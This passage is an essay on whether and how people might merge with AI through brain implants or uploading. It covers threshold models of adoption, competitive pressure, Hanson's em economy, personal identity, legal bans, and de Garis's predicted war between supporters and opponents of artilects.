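The process stops when r no longer changes. Granovetter applied the rule to crowds whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the thresholds vary little, with a standard deviation below about 12.2, no more than about six people join. If the standard deviation is slightly higher, nearly everyone joins. A poll that measured only the average threshold would give the same result for both crowds.

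The same problem affects polls on brain implants. Suppose 20% of a population want an implant whatever others do, which is roughly what some surveys found. Another 30% would get one once 15% of the population had, a further 30% would follow at 45%, and the remaining 20% never would. Adoption would rise to 20%, then 50%, then 80%. If the people waiting for 45% waited for 55% instead, adoption would stop at 50%. If the people waiting for 15% waited for 25%, it would stop at 20%. A pollster today would find 20% in favour and 80% against in all three populations.

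Nobody has measured these thresholds for merger, and the evidence from related choices is mixed. In the experiment by Meyer and colleagues, reading that a genetic service was popular barely made people more willing to use it, which suggests that few of them had thresholds between 10% and 90%. But in Weijers's surveys, acceptance of the experience machine was 26 points higher when all of a person's family and friends had already entered.

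Granovetter's model can allow for the stronger influence of friends. Suppose someone with a threshold of 50% sees that 48 of 100 people have joined a riot. They would normally stay out. But if 15 of their 20 friends have joined, and each friend counts double, the share they respond to is

(15 × 2 + 33) ÷ (20 × 2 + 80) = 63 ÷ 120 = 52.5%

so they join. Someone thinking about uploading would probably give a husband or daughter far more than double weight. Whole families might therefore leave together while the national figure was still low, and other families might all stay.

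Chance also affects the outcome. If crowds of 100 form at random from a large city with evenly spread thresholds, 37% of them will contain nobody with a threshold of 0, so no riot will start. Another 14% will have one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1, and will stop at a single rioter. Two countries with the same attitudes to implants could likewise end up with very different numbers of people who have them. But real populations may be less fragile. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in how individuals behave makes the outcome less sensitive to small differences between groups. For instance, someone who breaks a window on a whim can restart a stalled riot.

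Rioters can also go home, and Granovetter notes that a few departures can lead others to leave. People could abandon removable implants in the same way. But people who had uploaded destructively would have no bodies to return to, so even a brief craze would permanently reduce the biological population.

### The pressure to keep up

Refusing can also become harder because of other people's choices. D. Scott Phoenix, an entrepreneur who spent years building AI, made this argument at the TED conference in April 2026, in a talk that advised people to merge with AI, according to TED's summary, *Why humans should merge with AI*. Politico's *Silicon Valley Wants to Put a Chip in Your Brain* (May 2026) reports that he told his listeners a colleague would get a brain implant before they did, and that they would resist for a time, as they had with smartphones. Eventually, he said, the advantages would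 be too hard to compete with.

Most people who held out on smartphones eventually got one. According to Pew Research Center, 35% of American adults had a smartphone in 2011 and about 90% did in 2023. But many holdouts came to like the phones, so these figures don't show how much of the increase came from pressure.

An experiment on social media measured that pressure more directly. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked more than 1,000 US college students who used TikTok or Instagram how much money they would need to deactivate an account for four weeks while everyone else carried on. They then asked how much the students would need if all the other participants at their university were also being paid to quit. Finally, they asked whether students would pay, or need to be paid, for everyone to deactivate their accounts, including themselves.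 Real money was at stake, and the rules made an honest answer the best strategy.

| Average answers | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed if other participants were asked to quit too | $39 | $37 |
| Amount students would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay something for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |

A typical TikTok user wanted $55 to quit if others stayed, but would have paid $24 to have everyone quit. The most common reason students gave for still using the apps was fear of missing out. Many of these students were using the apps because others did, even though they would have preferred that everyone quit.

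Only about half of the students who started the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and those who did may have been unusually tired of social media. The researchers had also said they would carry out the mass deactivation only if they recruited two thirds of the students at a university. Participants in the Instagram study put the chance of that at about 45%. But the results don't just reflect a general dislike of technology, because when the researchers ran the same experiment with map apps, students on average wanted the apps to exist.

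Someone can thus use a product every day and still want to abolish it. A majority could vote to ban implants and then get them if the ban failed. Bursztyn and colleagues add that companies can profit by making life worse for people who don't use their product. Their example is Apple, whose phones show messages from rival phones in green bubbles that many teenagers dread. An implant company might design a way to hold meetings that people without implants could not follow.

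The pressure to accept brain surgery would have to be much stronger than the pressure in this experiment, where students valued four weeks of access to their accounts at $55. But losing a career is much worse than missing out on videos, and the young mathematicians who paid for AI they disliked were already trying to avoid losing theirs.

### Whether merging would help people compete

An implant can help someone compete only if the person adds something that the AI lacks. Brain cells send at most a few hundred signals a second, while computer chips perform billions of steps. If a job has to pass through a biological brain at some point, that part limits how fast anyone can finish it:

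speed-up = 1 ÷ (b + (1 − b) ÷ k)

- b is the share of the original working time that the brain must still supply.
- k is how many times faster the AI does the rest.

Suppose a worker's brain must do a tenth of the job and an implanted AI does the rest 1,000 times faster than a brain could. The worker finishes about ten times as fast as an unaided colleague. But a superintelligence could do all of nearly any intellectual job, and would finish 1,000 times as fast as the unaided colleague. The employer then has no reason to hire either person, even if the one with the implant outperforms everyone else in the office.

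This is a strong objection to the claim that competition will force people to merge, but it has two exceptions. Rules or customers may require a person, as chess tournaments do, and then people with implants would compete only with other people. Implants could also be valuable while AI still needs human help, but that period may end before healthy people can buy them. In 2026 AI proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics, while healthy people still could not buy an implant.

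Musk wants people to merge so that they stay in control, which is a different reason from keeping a job. The same bottleneck makes control difficult, because a person who could follow only a tiny part of what the AI half was thinking could do little to direct it.

Chalmers concludes that people who want to match the speed and capacity of machines will probably have to give up their "biological core entirely". They could replace the brain gradually, or scan it and then improve the copy. People are therefore unlikely to stop at implants if competition is strong enough to make them merge with machines.

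The changes might not stop at uploading. A copied brain would still have evolved for a different life, and an AI designed for the job might do it better and more cheaply. Sotala (2012), in *Technology will destroy human nature*, compares the likely result to "Spiegelman's monster". In the 1960s the biologist Sol Spiegelman let a virus's genetic material copy itself in test tubes that supplied everything it needed. Shorter strands copied faster, and after 74 rounds the material had lost more than four fifths of its length. Sotala argues that people will be tempted to discard human traits in the same way, and that those who do may outcompete those who refuse. A person who uploaded to stay competitive might then have to give up much of what they had hoped to save.

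### When a few people become billions

Most minds could be digital even if almost nobody agreed to upload. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson imagined a contract lawyer who has uploaded and is willing to copy herself as long as she believes a copy's life would be worth living. Each copy can borrow money to buy a computer to run on and repay the loan from its wages. She keeps making copies until wages fall to the lowest level she would accept. Other lawyers lose their jobs, and her copies become a large fraction of all contract lawyers.

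Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, extended this reasoning to a whole economy. He estimated that scans of about 1,000 people would supply enough talent for brain emulations, which he calls "ems", to compete for all kinds of jobs. Wages would then fall close to the cost of running an em. The first scans would destroy the brain, and companies would choose people at the peak of their careers. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* reports that he imagined billions or even trillions of copies of each person.

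Uploads could quickly become the majority even if almost everyone refused to upload. If 1,000 people uploaded and the number of uploads doubled every month through copying, uploads would outnumber the world's 8.3 billion people after 23 months, though only one person in 8.3 million would have left biological life.

The claim that most people will leave their bodies is separate from the claim that most minds will be digital. If AI systems count as minds, most minds could be digital even if nobody uploads. Polls on whether people would upload therefore provide evidence about the first claim but almost none about the second.

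Finding volunteers would probably not be hard. Torres notes that Altman has signed up with the company Nectome to have his brain uploaded when he dies. In Hanson's scenario, employers would want healthy people in mid-career, who have far more to lose, but they would need only 1,000 of them worldwide.

The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that there would be demand for uploads' work. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when uploads arrived. AI has since overtaken human experts at many tasks, and nobody has emulated a human brain. If AI can draft a contract more cheaply than an uploaded lawyer, nobody will lend her the money to make a billion copies of herself. Some uploads might still copy themselves because they liked the idea, but they would need another way to pay for the computers.

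Econlib's (2016) critique of the book suggests that employers would mainly copy the most docile workers, people with little private life who are content to serve. This seems reasonable if employers choose whom to copy. The digital majority would then be as unrepresentative of humanity in temperament as in origin.

Biological people would not necessarily be poor. Hanson expects them to lose their wages but own a share of a fast-growing economy, somewhat like retired people today. This would help only people who already owned something, and he advises acquiring assets that don't depend on wages. People without savings might see uploading as the only way to earn a living, which would bring back a harsher form of the pressure to merge.

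### Who would remain after ten generations

The biological population could eventually disappear even if only a minority of each generation left it. Suppose 20% of each generation upload before having children, and the rest have just enough children to replace themselves. Each generation would be 80% the size of the one before, so after ten generations, or roughly 250 years, the biological population would be about 11% of its original size.

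This result depends on when people upload and how many children are born. People who uploaded in old age would already have had their children, so their departure would not shrink the next generation. The people who stayed might also have larger families. If each generation of them raised a next generation 1.25 times its size, the population would stay constant, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. That would take about 2.6 children per woman in a country with low child mortality. The world average is about 2.2, and many rich countries are so far below that average that their populations would shrink even if nobody uploaded.

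The third assumption is that every generation is equally willing to leave. Children often share their parents' religion and values, and may inherit some of their temperament, so people who refuse to upload would tend to raise children who also refuse. The table shows how much this could matter if, in each case, 20% of the first generation leave and the people who stay have just enough children to replace themselves.

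| Who is willing to leave | Population after ten generations, as a share of the original |
|---|---|
| Everyone is equally likely to leave | 11% |
| Half are open to leaving and 40% of them go each time; children always take after their parents | 50% |
| The same, but one in ten children of refusers becomes open to leaving | 23% |

If children always share their parents' attitude to leaving, the people who are open to it almost disappear and the refusers remain. If some of the refusers' children are open to leaving, refusers still become the majority, but the population keeps shrinking, by only about 10% a generation in the long run.

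The Amish limit their use of modern technology, have large families and lose perhaps 15% of their children to the outside world. Their North American population still grew from about 5,000 around 1900 to roughly 400,000 today. Hanson raised the possibility in 1994 that small minorities who value very large families could eventually dominate the population.

But uploads could multiply, or AI could change people's opinions, in far less than 250 years. Selection among biological people would matter only if nothing else changed the balance first.

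Selection would also act on digital minds, and much faster. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Nick Bostrom asked what would happen if uploads could copy and modify themselves without restriction. The kinds that multiplied fastest would eventually outnumber the rest, whether or not their lives were worth living. Uploads might gain an advantage by replacing parts of their minds with standard modules bought from others, until nobody conscious remained. Or they might stay conscious but lose humour, love, art and play, because time spent on these would no longer help them compete.

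Bostrom did not claim that this would happen. Love and play might remain useful, for example for winning allies. But he argued that if they stopped being useful, only a globally coordinated policy could protect them, because any group that kept them voluntarily would fall behind. A population might therefore choose to upload for good reasons and still end up, after many rounds of copying, with successors it would not have wanted.

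### The dispute over survival

Many people would refuse to upload because they think it would kill them. Chalmers's best argument against this view starts with a man called Dave, who has 1% of his brain replaced every month with circuits that do exactly the same job. After 100 months his brain is entirely artificial. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Dave is the same person after each monthly replacement as he was before it.
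2. If that is true of every replacement, then the person at the end is the same as the person at the start.
3. So Dave survives.

Denying the first premise means believing that Dave dies in some particular month, although he behaves as usual and notices nothing. Denying the second means believing that small changes can each preserve a person but together destroy him, just as removing grains one by one eventually destroys a heap of sand, though no single grain seems to make the difference. Chalmers replies that Dave's stream of consciousness could continue without a break, which is as good a reason to believe in survival as people have in ordinary life. It is hard to see why doing the procedure in minutes instead of years would kill him, and at that speed it begins to resemble a destructive scan.

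In *Artificial You* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider rejects the idea that a person is a pattern of information that can move to a computer. If a hospital scanned a man named Dave and made two uploads from the scan, both would have his pattern, but two different people can't both be Dave. A rule that Dave survives only if there is just one copy would make his survival depend on what a technician did in another room. She also argues that ordinary objects move through space along a continuous path, whereas a person who uploaded would have to jump from a skull to a computer some distance away while the brain stayed behind.

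In her view, replacing the brain slowly does not remove these difficulties. Each piece of tissue is still destroyed and replaced, and the finished pattern could be copied just as easily. She also thinks artificial circuits might not support consciousness. If they did not, Dave's experience might fade during the procedure while he kept insisting that he felt fine. In a 2019 article for the Financial Times, she warned that merging with AI could amount to suicide for the human mind.

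Her objection about copies is strongest against the view that only the pattern matters. Someone could accept the objection and still think that Dave survives gradual replacement, because his brain keeps working in one place throughout. That person would agree to Moravec's operation but refuse a destructive scan. The doubt about consciousness applies to both procedures, and no test of behaviour can settle it.

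The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) distinguishes whether an upload would be conscious from whether it would be the same person. The public might respond very differently to doubts about each. Someone who thought an upload would feel nothing would have no reason to make one, except perhaps to comfort relatives. Someone who thought it would be a new, conscious person might want to leave one behind, as people want to leave children behind, but would probably wait until they were dying.

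People who firmly believe that uploading is death would not upload no matter how many others had, and their refusal would also hold others back. In the invented population described earlier, adoption reached 80%. Suppose the choice is uploading, and a third of the people who were waiting for 15% adoption decide that it is death. That third is only 10% of the population, but adoption now stops at 40%, short of the 45% that the next group is waiting for.

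The belief would be a much weaker barrier to gradual replacement. A patient might accept an artificial part after a stroke, and another when their memory began to fail. No doctor would ask them at any stage to leave biological life, and refusing the next repair could mean losing abilities that the earlier ones had preserved. This is probably the most likely way for people who reject uploading to become digital. But it is also the hardest to develop, because it needs parts that can take over from living brain tissue while the patient goes on thinking, and nobody has made such a part yet.

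### Bans and rights to refuse

People can escape a collective trap by agreement even when it is hard to escape alone, so law matters more here than it does for most consumer products. A legislature could ban enhancement implants or uploading, but people would have more reason to break such a ban than they have had to break bans on human cloning. Hanson expects large gains for the first cities to support ems and the first people to be scanned. One permissive country could be enough to undermine a ban, since uploads can travel over a cable. Hanson thinks strong global coordination could limit copying, but only with surveillance that would be hard to manage. In 1994 he recommended taxing uploads if people could not simply accept them, because the increase in total wealth could then benefit everyone.

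A right to refuse is easier to enact and already exists in some places. Wisconsin in 2006 and California in 2007 banned requiring anyone to have a microchip implanted. Employers can still promote the people who choose to have an implant, so such laws offer little protection against the pressure that Phoenix describes. A stronger law could forbid employers to take implants into account, but an employer who rewarded good work would still reward implants that improved it.

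People who accept implants need protection too. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. *Kafadaki çip!* (Bruns, 2026) reports that Europeans are still debating how to protect mental privacy. Strong privacy laws could make people more willing to merge, since many fear that someone else would control the device.

### Conflict between the two camps

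The computer scientist Hugo de Garis expects law to fail completely. In *The Artilect War*, he predicts that humanity will divide over whether to build "artilects", machines trillions of trillions of times more capable than people. Cosmists want to build artilects and treat this goal as a kind of religion. Terrans oppose building them because they might exterminate humanity. Cyborgs want to become artilects by adding parts to their brains, and some hope this will avoid the dispute, since everyone could do the same. De Garis thinks the Terrans will treat Cyborgs as enemies, because a brain with enough machinery added to it would be as alien and dangerous as an artilect.

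De Garis predicts a war that will kill billions of people. Once artilects or advanced cyborgs exist, it will be too late to defeat them, so the Terrans must attack first. The Cosmists can follow the same reasoning and will arm themselves in advance.

He got his figure by extending a curve through the death tolls of the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars. Three wars are too few to establish a trend, and no war since 1945 has come close to the curve. He also relies on votes he holds at the end of his talks, where audiences usually split between 60–40 and 40–60 on whether to build artilects. People who attend such talks are not typical. In polls that asked Americans similar questions, opponents far outnumbered supporters, so the camps would probably be much less equal than he assumes.

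A large majority might win through elections without fighting anyone, or it might find that a small group had gone ahead anyway. Torres argues that people who look forward to an AI-run world have not thought about how the handover would happen when almost nobody wants it. Torres offers this as a scenario rather than a recommendation, and supports only debate and persuasion.

Uploads could also endanger biological people. Econlib points out that fast uploads would live through many generations during one human lifetime, so a small risk of conflict in each could add up. At 1,000 times human speed, which Hanson considers typical for ems, they would experience 25 years in about nine days. If each nine-day period carried a 0.1% risk of an attack on biological people, the risk over 25 calendar years would be about 63%. This assumes that the risk never falls, but two groups that had traded peacefully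 for centuries of em time might trust each other more.

De Garis's strongest point is that people are more likely to act desperately when they believe a way out is about to close, as depositors do in a bank run. If opponents of merger expected to lose their influence permanently within a year, a few might turn to violence even if most remained peaceful. Family ties would discourage violence. Terrans whose parents had uploaded or whose children had implants would find it hard to support a war against them, but a small group of uploads who had cut off contact would have few defenders.
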